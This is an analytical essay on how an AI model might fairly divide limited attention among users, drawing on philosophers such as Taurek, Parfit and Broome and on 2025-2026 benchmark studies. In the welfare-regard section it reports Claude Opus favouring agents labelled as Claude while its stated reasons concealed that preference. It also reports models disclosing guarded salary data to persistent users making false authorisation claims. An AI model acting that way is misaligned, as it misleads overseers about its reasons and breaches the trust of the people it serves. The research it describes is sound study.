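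| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 20 | 50 | 40 | 70 | |
| Equal shares | 3 hours, rises to 26 | 3 hours, rises to 65 | 3 hours, rises to 52 | 3 hours, rises to 73 | 36 |
| Maximum benefit | 2 hours, rises to 24 | 6 hours, rises to 80 | 4 hours, rises to 56 | None, stays at 70 | 50 |
| Worst off first | 10 hours, rises to 40 | None, stays at 50 | 2 hours, rises to 48 | None, stays at 70 | 28 |

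Dev's insistence makes no difference to any of these divisions.

Under equal shares, Ana and Ben could both complain about the 3 hours that go to Dev. Ben would gain 15 points from those hours, and he and Ana would disagree about which of them should get the time instead.

Under maximum benefit, Ana has the strongest complaint. She is by far the worst off, and she gets 2 hours only because Ben and Chloe can't use any more. If Ben could use 8 hours, she would get nothing. The gap between her and Ben grows from 30 points to 56. Dev might also object to getting nothing, but giving him an hour would add 1 point for him and take at least 2 from somebody else.

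Ben could object to the worst-off rule because, compared with maximum benefit, he loses 30 points and Chloe loses 8 so that Ana can gain 16. He might accept that loss because Ana's need is much greater. But the strict rule doesn't limit how much others can lose for a small gain to the worst-off person. If Ana gained only a tenth of a point per hour, she would still get 10 hours, and Ben would forgo 30 points so that she could gain 1. This is like the objection that treating the sickest first ignores how much good the treatment does.

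*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* finds that debate in transplantation also comes down to favouring the worst off or maximising total benefit.

### Whether the numbers should count

The maximum-benefit rule adds up gains to different people. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that this is a mistake even when the choice is between one life and five. He imagined owning a life-saving drug. David will die unless he gets all of it, and five other people will die unless each gets a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin if all six were strangers to him, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

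One of his arguments goes from what David may do to what you may do:

1. If the drug were David's, he could permissibly save himself and let the five die.
2. If David may choose the outcome that is best for him, anyone without special obligations may choose it on his behalf.
3. So you have no duty to save the five merely because there are more of them.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejected the second step. Most people think we may give our own lives extra weight, but this permission to favour *ourselves* doesn't extend to a bystander who has nothing to lose. Suppose you can easily save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Many would forgive the second stranger for saving his own arm if the choice were his. By Taurek's second step, you too could then save the arm and let the first stranger die. Taurek accepted this, but Parfit could think of no one else who combined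 these beliefs.

Taurek's other argument concerns what people lose:

1. A death matters because of what it means to the person who dies.
2. None of the five loses more because four others die as well.
3. So nobody in the group faces a greater loss than David does.
4. Someone who is equally concerned about all six therefore has no reason to prefer the five, and should give each person an equal chance.

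The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth does not follow. Fifty headaches over one person's lifetime involve more suffering than one headache. Parfit argued that the same is true if fifty people have one headache each, though no single person feels the total. He also denied that saving the larger group shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." A coin toss would have the same odds if four of the five were not in danger, so it is hard to see how it shows concern for those four. Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a middle position in which numbers matter but need not always be decisive.

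Taurek's exception for shared resources applies to most AI systems. In his example, a volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a few at the south, and the only Coast Guard ship can't save both groups. Taurek did not deny that the captain may have a duty to sail north. The ship belongs to everyone, and people who don't know where on the island they will be could all agree in advance to save the larger group, because that policy gives each of them the best chance. An assistant that serves its subscribers from a common pool is like this ship, so it could favor the larger group even if Taurek were right about privately owned drugs.

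The agreement fails, though, if some people know they live in the south, because they would be paying an equal share for a ship that will always sail north. People who speak a rare language or have an unusual disability are in the same position with an assistant that always puts the most common problems first. They could reasonably insist that some of its capacity be reserved for them, or that they pay less.

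### Broome on fairness and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome agrees with Taurek that a coin toss would be fair to David and the five, but thinks you should save the five anyway. He separates fairness from the other reasons for helping someone. Fairness requires a carer to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. If Maria's claim is twice as strong as Tom's, she should get twice as much. Giving everything to Maria would ignore Tom's claim.

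When a good can't be divided, people can be given a chance of getting it instead of a share. David and each of the five have equally strong claims to survive, so fairness requires equal chances, which a coin toss provides. If the claims were unequal, a weighted lottery would give the stronger ones better odds. But in *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) held that the greater good of saving the five outweighs the unfairness to David. On this view, fairness is also purely comparative, so an assistant could be perfectly fair to people with equal claims without helping any of them. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that such people have been treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if they all get nothing.

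To apply this to the four people, suppose that anyone below 75 points has a claim to help, measured by how many points they are short. Ana's claim is then 55, Ben's 25, Chloe's 35 and Dev's 5, for a total of 120. Dividing the hours in proportion gives Ana 5.5, Ben 2.5, Chloe 3.5 and Dev half an hour. Together they gain 38 points, slightly more than under equal shares, and over half of Ana's gain comes from hours she would not get under maximum benefit.

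The difficulty is where to set the line. If it were at 100 instead of 75, Dev would get more than an hour and a half. Critics of Broome raise a similar problem about weighted lotteries, since nobody can say whether one patient's claim to a kidney is 1.5 or 2 times as strong as another's. But a carer doesn't need exact weights to see that Dev's claim is much weaker than Ana's, or that a weak claim still counts.

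A lottery would be wasteful here. If the assistant drew lots for a single block of 12 hours, and the winner couldn't pass on unused hours, the average gain would be only 19.5 points. Lots make more sense for the free slot on Thursday afternoon, because ten employees can't usefully share it. They can also reduce the incentive to misreport one's need.

### Giving extra weight to the worse off

Strict priority to the worst off lets a trivial gain for Ana outweigh any loss to Ben. Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997) discusses a more flexible view, called the *priority view* or *prioritarianism*. On this view, benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, but a large enough benefit to someone better off can still take priority.

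The priority view differs from a concern for equality. If the assistant brought Dev down from 70 points to 40 without helping anyone, the four people would become more equal, but on the priority view this would not be better in any respect, because nobody gains.

In mathematical terms, the assistant chooses the shares that maximise

*f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + *f*(*w*₃) + *f*(*w*₄),

where each *w* is one person's final wellbeing and *f* is a function that rises ever more slowly. The slope of *f* is the weight of an extra point at that level.

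Suppose *f* is the logarithm, so that a point counts in inverse proportion to how well off the person already is. Before anyone gets help, an hour is worth 2/20 for Ana, 5/50 for Ben and 4/40 for Chloe, which all equal 0.1, and about 0.014 for Dev. The values for Ana, Ben and Chloe fall at the same rate as the hours add up, so they get 4 hours each and Dev gets none. The three end at 28, 70 and 56, for a total gain of 44 points.

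A steeper function helps Ana more. If the weight of a point falls with the square of wellbeing, she gets about 8 hours, Chloe a little under 3 and Ben a little over 1, and the total gain drops to about 33. The priority view doesn't determine which function is right. Persad and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen's observation that justice requires giving more to the deprived person but doesn't specify how much more. Whoever sets the weights for an assistant should publish them, because choosing them is a moral judgment that the data can't settle.

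### Many small benefits against one grave need

Even with these weights, enough small benefits can outweigh a large one. Suppose the assistant could spend 10 hours on Ana, raising her from 20 to 40, or answer 600 one-minute questions from people who are at 70 and would gain a tenth of a point each. With logarithmic weights, the 600 small gains together count for more than Ana's gain. Ana would come first only if there were 485 questions or fewer. A service with millions of users could nearly always find enough small questions to justify neglecting somebody in serious trouble.

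Persad and colleagues describe a version of this problem in medicine. A *quality-adjusted life-year* (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a factor for how healthy it is. Capping many people's teeth could produce as many QALYs as treating a few people's appendicitis. The two programmes treat individuals very differently, but a rule based only on the total can't distinguish them.

One response, Taurek's, is to refuse to add up benefits to different people. He pointed out that many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. Refusing to add keeps the 600 people's combined benefits from outweighing Ana's, but it also means that saving a million people from agony would be no better than saving one.

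Parfit considered a less drastic explanation, that we may favour the person with the grave need only because he would otherwise be the worst off. He tested this by imagining many people who were in agony yesterday and one person who had only minor pain. Today we can spare that one person a day of agony or spare each of the many a day of minor pain. Anyone we don't help will have had one day of agony and one day of minor pain. The one person is not the worst off over the two days, so anyone who still wants to help him must have some other reason.

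Small pains can add up within a life, so the reason to help one person in agony before many people in lesser pain can't be that small pains never add up. Parfit thought that a person might sensibly prefer one day of agony to a thousand days of lesser pain. He suggested separating the urgency of a person's claim from the badness of the outcome. A million people suffering would then be worse than one person suffering, and we should save the million if the harms were equal, but someone facing a much greater harm could still have the most urgent claim.

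For an assistant, this could mean ignoring very small benefits when somebody else's need is grave. Any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, and the cut-off should apply to what a person gains over time, not to each request. A tenth of a point once is trivial, but the same help every day for a year comes to 36.5 points, more than Ana could gain from her 10 hours. It might be safer to set aside some capacity for grave needs, so that minor questions, however numerous, can't use it up.

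### From life-saving treatment to everyday attention

Almost all the examples above involve death, which may distort the choice of principles. In a reply to both sides of the complete lives debate, John McMillan and Tony Hope argued that quality-of-life measures seem least plausible when they alone decide who lives, and much more reasonable when a health service must choose between two drugs that make people better without affecting how long they live. Most of an assistant's work is like the choice between drugs.

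Attention also differs from a donor heart because it can be divided. David needs the whole drug, so any rule for his case must leave someone with nothing, but an assistant can give Ana 4 hours without excluding Ben. This allows compromises that hospitals often can't make and removes much of the need for coin tosses. But half of a visa application may be useless, and ten minutes with each of six distressed people may help none of them.

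Repeating the choice makes a bigger difference. Suppose the assistant has another 12 hours tomorrow, no new requests arrive, and waiting does no harm. If it maximises benefit on both days, Ana gets 10 hours in all, Ben 6, Chloe 4 and Dev 4. If it puts the worst off first on both days, Ana and Chloe get the same totals, and Ben and Dev get 5 each. The rules gave very different results for one day, but over two days they differ only in whether one hour goes to Ben or Dev, so most of the one-day difference was about who should wait.

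This supports treating the sickest first, a rule that Persad and colleagues excluded. They objected that it wrongly assumes the shortage is temporary, but acknowledged that it makes sense when the shortage really is. Everyday attention is often short for only an hour or a day, so helping the person in the most urgent trouble first may take little from anyone else. Kerstein and Bognar also defended the rule because good health at other times doesn't cancel someone's present pain. Persad and colleagues replied that dentists rightly ask patients to accept the pain of a root canal for the sake of later health, and that their own system was meant for extending lives, not relieving pain. An assistant mostly deals with troubles that their system wasn't meant for. But if a more urgent case arrives every day, Ben could wait indefinitely, and the assumption of temporary scarcity would be as false for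 him as for the patient with the slow liver disease.

Benefits are harder to compare in everyday help than in medicine. Persad and colleagues chose to count life-years partly because everyone can agree that they are valuable, and counting them avoids intrusive judgements about how people live. An assistant has no such unit for comparing a translation, a tax problem and a conversation about a divorce. If it guessed that Ben gains 5 points an hour and Chloe 4, an error of a quarter in Chloe's figure would erase the difference between them, but an error of that size would still leave Dev far from both. So the assistant can reasonably act on large differences and treat people as equal when the differences are small, as Emanuel and colleagues recommended for patients with similar prognoses.

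Some losses can't be made up for later. An appeal against an eviction may be worthless a day after the deadline, and someone who is thinking of suicide tonight may not be alive tomorrow. These cases are much closer to hospital triage, and an assistant shouldn't put the person off today because it might be able to help tomorrow. If Ana's appeal is due at midnight and Ben's exam is next month, the assistant should help Ana first, even though Ben gains more from each hour. If her appeal is due next month and his exam is tomorrow morning, it can help Ben tonight without failing Ana, as long as it keeps enough time for her before the deadline.

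## Whether current AI systems favour the most insistent or distressed

Developers may want an assistant to help Ana before her midnight deadline, but the assistant will divide its time according to what its training has taught it to respond to. Anthropic's constitution describes the character the company hopes its Claude models will have, including "warmth and care for the humans it interacts with and beyond". The forum essay *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* quotes this phrase and doubts that training produces such care, comparing a model's caring to working out what people want to hear and saying it. If the essay is right, a caring model could easily be persuaded to help Dev, or to leave someone without help because she says she is fine.

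Experiments from 2025 and 2026 address parts of this question, covering obedience to rank, reactions to a distressed AI, the division of money among written appeals, and medical advice to one patient at a time.

### Obeying a stated order of priority

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on serving several principals at once. Models mostly learn from conversations with a single user. The interfaces in the study had no separate channels for different people, so the model received everyone's messages as one block of text, with a name attached to each.

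In their formal version of the problem, the assistant chooses the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*),

where each *U* is how well the action serves one user and each *w* is that user's priority. A policy also forbids some actions outright, such as showing salaries to people without permission. The researchers set the priorities in advance, so the benchmark tests whether a model can follow a given order of priority, and a model doesn't have to work out a fair one.

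In the first scenario, simulated colleagues with authority levels from 1 to 10 send instructions that may conflict. A chief executive might order a halt to the development of a new product while an engineer asks the assistant to carry on. The assistant has to list the instructions it accepts, and it loses marks both for accepting ones it should refuse and for refusing valid ones. A separate score, execution accuracy, measures whether it then carries the instructions out correctly, using conditions that are easy to check, such as a word limit. Conflict between users lowered this score for nearly every model:

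| Model | Execution accuracy when users agree | When users conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |

The best models rarely chose the wrong instructions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 for selection, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 96.9. Newer models did not always score higher, though. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, down from 94.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.1.

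A model scores well here by obeying whoever ranks highest. If Dev were the chief executive, a model with a perfect score would put his instructions first, however badly off Ana was. Yang and colleagues call the fixed hierarchy a parameter of the test rather than a recommendation, and warn that relying on seniority alone could entrench imbalances of power. They also suggest that a model without a rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording, and so the most insistent user. This is a conjecture, because they did not vary how assertively people wrote while keeping their rank the same.

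The second scenario comes closer to testing persistence. The assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and some users try to obtain it with false claims of authorisation or by playing a role. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth. So a user who keeps asking can sometimes get information they wouldn't get by asking once. But a longer conversation also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so the lower scores don't show that the pressure itself made the model more likely to disclose information.

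Refusing more often is a poor remedy. GPT-5.6-Sol leaked almost nothing, with a privacy score of 99.9, but it scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information.

The third scenario, scheduling a meeting, shows how people who say too little can lose out. GLM-5.3, the most successful model at this task, found a valid time in 85.2 percent of cases when participants disclosed their full availability, and in 75.0 percent when they disclosed only part of it. Llama 3 70B, a much older model, often fixed a time before asking for missing availability. Success was also less likely with larger groups. An assistant that doesn't ask will serve the people who volunteered their constraints and inconvenience the rest, even if nobody pressed it to.

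### A distressed colleague

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether models show consideration for each other's welfare. It did vary distress, but only in another AI. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 had about 12 minutes left in its session and needed roughly that long to finish its own programming task. Another agent, which was working on a difficult mathematical proof, then posted a message on a shared forum. Opus could either reply or continue with its own work.

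The message came in five versions, and Opus made 150 decisions about each. A separate model rated how distressed each version sounded, from 0 to 3.

| Level | What the other agent reported | Distress rating | How often Opus replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Steady progress | 1 | 1.3% |
| Mild | Slower than it had hoped, but it has a path | 1 | 0% |
| Moderate | The proof isn't clicking, and it is regrouping | 2 | 0.7% |
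| High | Stuck for hours, frustrated, doubts it can finish | 2 | 94.7% |
| Extreme | Completely stuck, exhausted and demoralised | 3 | 100% |

The messages differ in more than tone, which weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence that distress attracts attention. An agent that is regrouping still has something to try, while one that has been stuck for hours may need help. The reply rate rose from under 1 percent to almost 95 percent between two messages with the same distress rating. The rating scale is coarse, so the second message may still have sounded more distressed, but Opus could have been responding mainly to the news that the other agent was stuck. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing replies to a calm message from an agent that can't finish with replies to an anguished one from an agent that has nearly finished.

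Nobody else was asking for help, either. Replying took time from Opus's own task, so the experiment shows how Opus weighed a colleague's trouble against its own work, but not whether it would have passed over a quieter colleague with a greater need.

The effect was also much weaker in a live version, where each agent worked on its own task and reading the forum was optional. The struggling agent had instructions to be candid about how badly things were going. Opus comforted or praised it in 15 percent of sessions and offered help in 3 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered help in 29 percent, and Grok 4.3 never did, apparently because it got stuck in a loop of posting that it was idle. A model may therefore fail to respond to most agents in distress while it is busy, even if it nearly always responds to them when it has to choose.

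Sending more messages did not help. In the 80 sessions where Grok was the struggling agent and a different model could respond, Grok posted 6,730 messages, or about 84 per session, and received support in only one session. One Gemini agent found the constant updates disruptive and reported them to the human in charge. This is some evidence that asking most often doesn't always get an agent help, but Grok's messages were more status updates than pleas, so they were less clear as requests than eleven messages from a person about the same refund.

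### What the rest of the queue loses

Opus became less likely to help one agent when doing so meant neglecting others. In another of Cassel and colleagues' experiments, it monitored conversations in which one AI agent insulted another while asking for help with code. Opus could let a conversation continue or step in, and its instructions stated how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in.

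| Other conversations left unreviewed | How often Opus stepped in |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 68.3% |
| 30 | 48.3% |
| 60 | 35.0% |
| 100 | 28.3% |
| 200 | 18.3% |

These figures cover three of the six conversations the researchers tried. In the other three, Opus stepped in at least 80 percent of the time, however many other conversations there were. So a visible case of mistreatment sometimes, but not always, outweighed 200 conversations that Opus knew only as a number. Opus did not know whether anything was wrong in those 200, so it is hard to say how often it should have stepped in.

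Given this result, developers could add a simple safeguard by telling the assistant how many people are waiting and, if possible, what they need. An assistant that sees only Dev's message, with no mention of Ana, may treat his request as if it took nothing from anyone else. How much restraint the added information produces would depend on the model. When stepping in meant leaving about 30 conversations unreviewed, GPT-5.5 stepped in 24 percent of the time and Grok 97 percent.

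How an agent asks for help may matter too. Cassel and colleagues gave two purchasing agents separate budgets and shopping lists. One could complete its list only if the other transferred $1,987 and dropped an item from its own list. GPT-5.5 sent the same refusal every turn as an Opus agent's requests became more insistent. In another session, Opus at first refused because it thought it would have to give up first-aid supplies. The other agent pointed out that Opus could give up some desk chairs instead, and Opus admitted its mistake and transferred the money. Two sessions don't prove much, but an assistant should respond this way, changing its decision when it learns something relevant rather than when a demand is repeated.

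Opus was less impartial about who was asking. It gave the other agent the money in 55.0 percent of sessions when the researchers labelled that agent Claude Opus 4.8, but in only 20.6 percent when they labelled it GPT-5.5. The model actually behind the label made no detectable difference. This is a version of the test in which two brothers swap illnesses, and Opus failed it because the label changed its decision while the other agent's situation stayed the same.

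Opus's visible explanations hid this preference. It mostly said it was maximising efficiency when it gave money to agents labelled as Claude, and focusing on its own task when it withheld money from others. The other four models showed no general preference for their own kind in this setting. Still, if people send their own AI agents to ask a shared assistant for help, some could lose out because of the brand they chose.

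### Dividing money among written appeals

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how 14 models judged requests for financial help from people competing for the same money. The 600 appeals were for help with medical bills, rent or education, and Lukk wrote their templates by hand after studying about 1.3 million crowdfunding campaigns. The models rated appeals one at a time, ranked several, or divided $10,000 among the people asking.

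Some groups of appeals were identical except for the names, which suggested different races or genders. The typical model divided the money equally every time. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving each person a different story too, and rotated the names among the stories so that the effect of the names could still be measured across many groups. The share of equal splits fell to 2 percent for race and 28 percent for gender. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women from $25 to $102.

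These gaps are small compared with the other differences in what people received, and equal splits are less natural when the stories differ. But names should matter no more when the stories differ than when they match. Lukk offers several explanations for the equal splits in the obvious comparisons. The models may detect a test for bias, they may have seen similar tests in training, or they may correctly treat a name as no reason to give someone less.

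Auditors should therefore disguise their tests. If they send an assistant two identical requests from users with different sign-up dates, it may treat them equally because the comparison is obvious. A direct test of insistence should also be disguised. Auditors could keep the circumstances of all four people in the running example fixed, have Dev write once in some trials and eleven times in others, and vary the irrelevant details enough to hide the purpose. Neither Lukk nor Cassel and colleagues ran that comparison.

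The format also mattered. The models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants over white ones when rating appeals one at a time, but placed Asian claimants slightly lower than white ones when ranking appeals side by side. These effects were tiny, but they show that the same model's bias can reverse depending on whether it scores each request as it arrives or compares everyone in the queue.

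The reason someone needed help had a much larger effect. In one set of rent appeals, everyone was facing eviction, but one person had been laid off after months of weak sales, another had quit to look for better work, and another had lost a job through drinking. On average, people whose trouble had an external cause received $469 more than those who had made an unlucky choice, who received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. Among people with a stigmatised cause, those who said they were tackling the problem, for example by getting sober, received $795 more than those who didn't. These differences are large, given that an equal split of $10,000 among five people would be $2,000 each.

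This pattern matches research on whom the public considers deserving of welfare, which finds that people are less generous when they think someone had control over their misfortune. Lukk uses it to describe the models' behaviour and does not endorse it. The models were responding to blame as well as need. Someone who honestly mentions drinking can get less than an equally desperate person with a more sympathetic story, even if neither is insistent. All the appeals had similarly polite endings, so the study can't show whether pleading harder would have raised more money.

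### Equality and need in rare-disease cases

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, concluded that models favour equal distribution over need. They gave 11 models 208 cases, each with two defensible options that served different principles from a set of four: benefiting the patient, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's choices, and justice. The models had to answer with a single letter. When one option served justice, the models chose it 57 to 70 percent of the time. In these choices, the most common kind of justice was what the researchers called equality, ahead of need.

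But "equality" here has the unusual meaning of whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Choosing it could mean refusing one patient a treatment that costs $2 million a year, which is quite different from giving Ana and Dev three hours each. "Need" meant considering that sicker patients might require the same resources, so it could also count against the patient in the case. Each case set two of the four broad principles against each other, so the models did not have to choose directly between equality and need. The study is better evidence that models give weight to budgets than that they would ignore the worst off.

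Where the options allowed it, GPT models also had 5.7 times the odds of respecting the patient's wishes when an individual was deciding rather than a committee. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias. However, they did not present the same case with different deciders, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the effect. If the effect is real, an assistant might give Ana's request different weight depending on whether the message came from her or from a panel reviewing her case.

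### Ranking people who need housing

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used real records from homeless services in St. Louis, where staff decide which households get scarce places. It began with a small test in which eight models compared ten pairs of households. One household in each pair would get transitional housing, which comes with more support, and the other emergency shelter.

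When given only predictions of whether each household would become homeless again, seven of the eight models mostly favoured the household with the better prospects, whereas local policy puts the most vulnerable first. When given only details such as income and disability, the models followed neither principle consistently, much like untrained people in an earlier experiment. A model may therefore not adopt an organisation's priorities unless designers specify them.

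The researchers then asked two models to rank 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people by comparing them in pairs. To keep the records confidential, they ran the models on their own computers, so they could use only small ones, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model ranked each group twice. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that they were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

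| Group | Llama's two rankings | DeepSeek's two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The rankings barely correlated with the official vulnerability scores (between about −0.2 and 0.2). This is weak evidence of a mistake, because those scores have problems, including bias, and they predicted caseworkers' decisions poorly for families and young people. Inconsistency between runs is harder to defend, because it makes a family's place in the queue depend on which run the office happened to use. Unanswered questions were among the strongest influences on some rankings, and the most important factors changed from one run to the next. A person who found a question about self-harm too painful to answer might therefore move up or down for no good reason.

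Part of the disagreement arose because each run compared only a random 40 percent of the pairs, since comparing them all would have taken too long. A follow-up paper, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), separates two kinds of consistency. One is how similar the rankings from repeated runs are, which improves as the model makes more comparisons. The other is whether the judgements within a run fit together. If a model puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Chloe, and Chloe ahead of Ana, no ranking can match all three judgements.

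The second kind has a simple measure,

*ζ* = 1 − *T*/*T*ₘₐₓ,

where *T* is the number of these circular trios and *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. In a large group, *ζ* is close to 1 − 4*r*, where *r* is the share of all trios that are circular. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would make a quarter of them circular and score about 0. If only 5 percent were circular, it would score about 0.8.

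Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models on the three homeless groups and on emergency patients. Llama contradicted itself least in all four groups. Qwen's rankings varied least from run to run in all four, but it also contradicted itself most in three of them, so doing well on one measure did not guarantee doing well on the other. The results are weak evidence about today's largest models, and neither measure shows whether a ranking is fair. A model that always put the longest message first would score perfectly on both. Developers can use these measures to reject an erratic model, but they would need a different test to detect one that favours insistent people.

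### People who play down their need

If a model relies on what people say about their own condition, those who understate it may lose as much as those who exaggerate gain. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three WhatsApp health chatbots, which support people with hearing problems in South Africa, women with diabetes in Kenya, and patients with breathing problems in India. An AI model played the patients, using profiles that local experts had checked against real conversations. Some of the simulated patients reported an emergency and then played it down. Real patients do this because they are frightened, can't afford treatment, or don't want to lose a day's pay.

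The chatbots often recognised the emergency at first and then reversed their assessment, although the patient had given no new medical information. In one conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. When she added that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot told her this could be normal. At the start, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its advice in only 2 of the 9 scenarios of this type.

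These patients were also insistent, but they were pushing for less help. They repeated a view and the chatbots gave in. The study did not test whether the chatbots would also give in to someone who kept demanding more help, and a cautious medical chatbot might respond differently to the two kinds of pressure.

After several rounds of revision, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its emergency advice in every such scenario. A woman bleeding at 18 weeks pregnant told it that the amount was tiny, the bleeding had stopped, she didn't want to waste anyone's time, she had no pain, her partner was at work, and she had read online that spotting was common. Each time, it told her to go to hospital. The South African chatbot improved less. It stopped reassuring the parent of a child with possible meningitis, but never recommended anything stronger than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

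Some of the failures came from the software around the model. One chatbot warned a new mother about her blood pressure, but the software closed the conversation because she replied with a polite acknowledgement. Similarly, a support service that takes "thanks" to mean the problem is solved will stop helping its most polite users first. The fix for the chatbot was to keep conversations open until any safety concern was resolved.

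These results deserve some caution because the lead researchers work for UserTrace, which makes the testing system, and the same model played the patients and judged the answers. The researchers also added scenarios between rounds, so the overall scores before and after are not strictly comparable. Still, Mittal and colleagues argue convincingly that someone who wants to hear that everything is fine will probably like a chatbot that says so, and that a company that relies on satisfaction ratings may never notice the mistake.

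Asking questions is the obvious remedy when people understate their problems, but models often don't ask. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models medical conversations in stages, with early messages sometimes lacking facts needed to choose the right level of care. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and practical, the models asked for the missing information in only 33.5 percent of the cases where they should have. They often recommended seeing a professional instead. This may be safe for the individual patient, but it uses up an appointment that a question might have made unnecessary.

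Hua and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, by Ramaswamy and others. The service gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at home. An assistant that makes both errors this often would move people with minor problems to the front of the queue and leave out some people with emergencies.

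Chatbots did much better with psychiatric emergencies when the messages included all the relevant facts. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot these facts in a single message, typically more than 500 words long. The chatbots rated only 5.5 percent of emergencies as less urgent than they were. In some of these cases, they identified a severe decline but classed it as something that could wait a day or two because the person was not suicidal or violent. People whose crisis lacks the familiar signs may therefore be at a disadvantage even if they describe it fully. Few people in crisis will write 500 well-chosen words, so these results probably show what chatbots can do under good conditions.

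In 97.1 percent of the errors, the chatbots overstated the urgency. They did especially badly on cases that needed attention within a week, getting only 19.6 percent of them right. Overstating urgency is often the safer mistake when a chatbot advises one person, but it is less safe when many people are waiting for the same three social workers. If the assistant marks nearly all of them as urgent, its ratings no longer help the social workers decide whom to visit first, and the order may come to depend on who wrote earliest or who keeps calling back.

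## How people exaggerate need when priority depends on it

Hospitals and housing agencies have long ranked people by some measure of need. When a higher score can get someone a liver or an apartment, people have a reason to raise it. The best evidence of how they respond comes from organ transplantation, because registries record how sick patients were and how hospitals treated them.

### Intensive care and the American liver list

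Until March 2002, American patients in intensive care ranked ahead of all others on their local liver waiting list. The aim was to treat the sickest first, and patients in intensive care are usually very sick. But doctors decide who to admit to intensive care, so a hospital could move a patient up the list by admitting them.

*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) recounts allegations against the University of Illinois, whose hospital competed with others in Chicago for livers. Some of its ICU patients reportedly spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, eventually fined the university $2 million.

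On March 1, 2002, the network that runs the liver transplant lists stopped counting ICU status and waiting time and began ranking patients by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses three blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die soon without a transplant. Snyder compared the 5,221 transplants in the year before the change with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of patients who came from an ICU fell from 24 to 13 percent, even though patients were slightly sicker on average. If illness alone had determined ICU admission, the share should have risen.

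| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Share from an ICU, areas with one transplant centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Share from an ICU, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD score of ICU patients, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD score of ICU patients, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Most of the change happened where hospitals competed for the same livers. Before the reform, ICU patients in those areas were healthier than ICU patients elsewhere, but afterwards they were not. Snyder warns that this doesn't prove competition caused the gaming, since areas with several transplant centres may differ in other ways.

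The gaming doesn't seem to have diverted livers from the sickest patients. If it had, transplant recipients should have been sicker after the reform, especially in competitive areas, but Snyder found no such difference. Hospitals apparently used intensive care to move their own sickest patients up the waiting list, and these efforts cancelled each other out.

Suppose two hospitals each have a patient waiting for the same liver, and the first hospital's patient is slightly sicker. If both hospitals are honest, the sicker patient gets the liver. If both admit their patients to intensive care to raise their priority, the sicker patient still gets it, but two intensive care beds go to people who may not need them. If only the second hospital does this, its healthier patient gets the liver. A doctor at the first hospital could reasonably feel that being honest would betray the patient. Similarly,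 if personal AI agents all exaggerated their users' needs equally to a shared assistant, the order among those users might not change much, but people without an agent would be helped later.

### False dialysis reports in Germany

Blood tests are harder to manipulate than ICU admissions, but a hospital could still raise a patient's MELD score, without tampering with any blood sample, by reporting dialysis that never took place. One of the three tests used in the score measures creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Dialysis removes creatinine, so it would make a patient with failing kidneys look healthier. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* explains that the formula corrects for this by using a fixed creatinine value of 4.0 mg/dl for anyone who has had at least two dialysis sessions in the past week. In the standard formula,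 creatinine contributes 9.57 times its natural logarithm, so raising it from a normal 1.0 to 4.0 adds about 13 points on a scale from 6 to 40.

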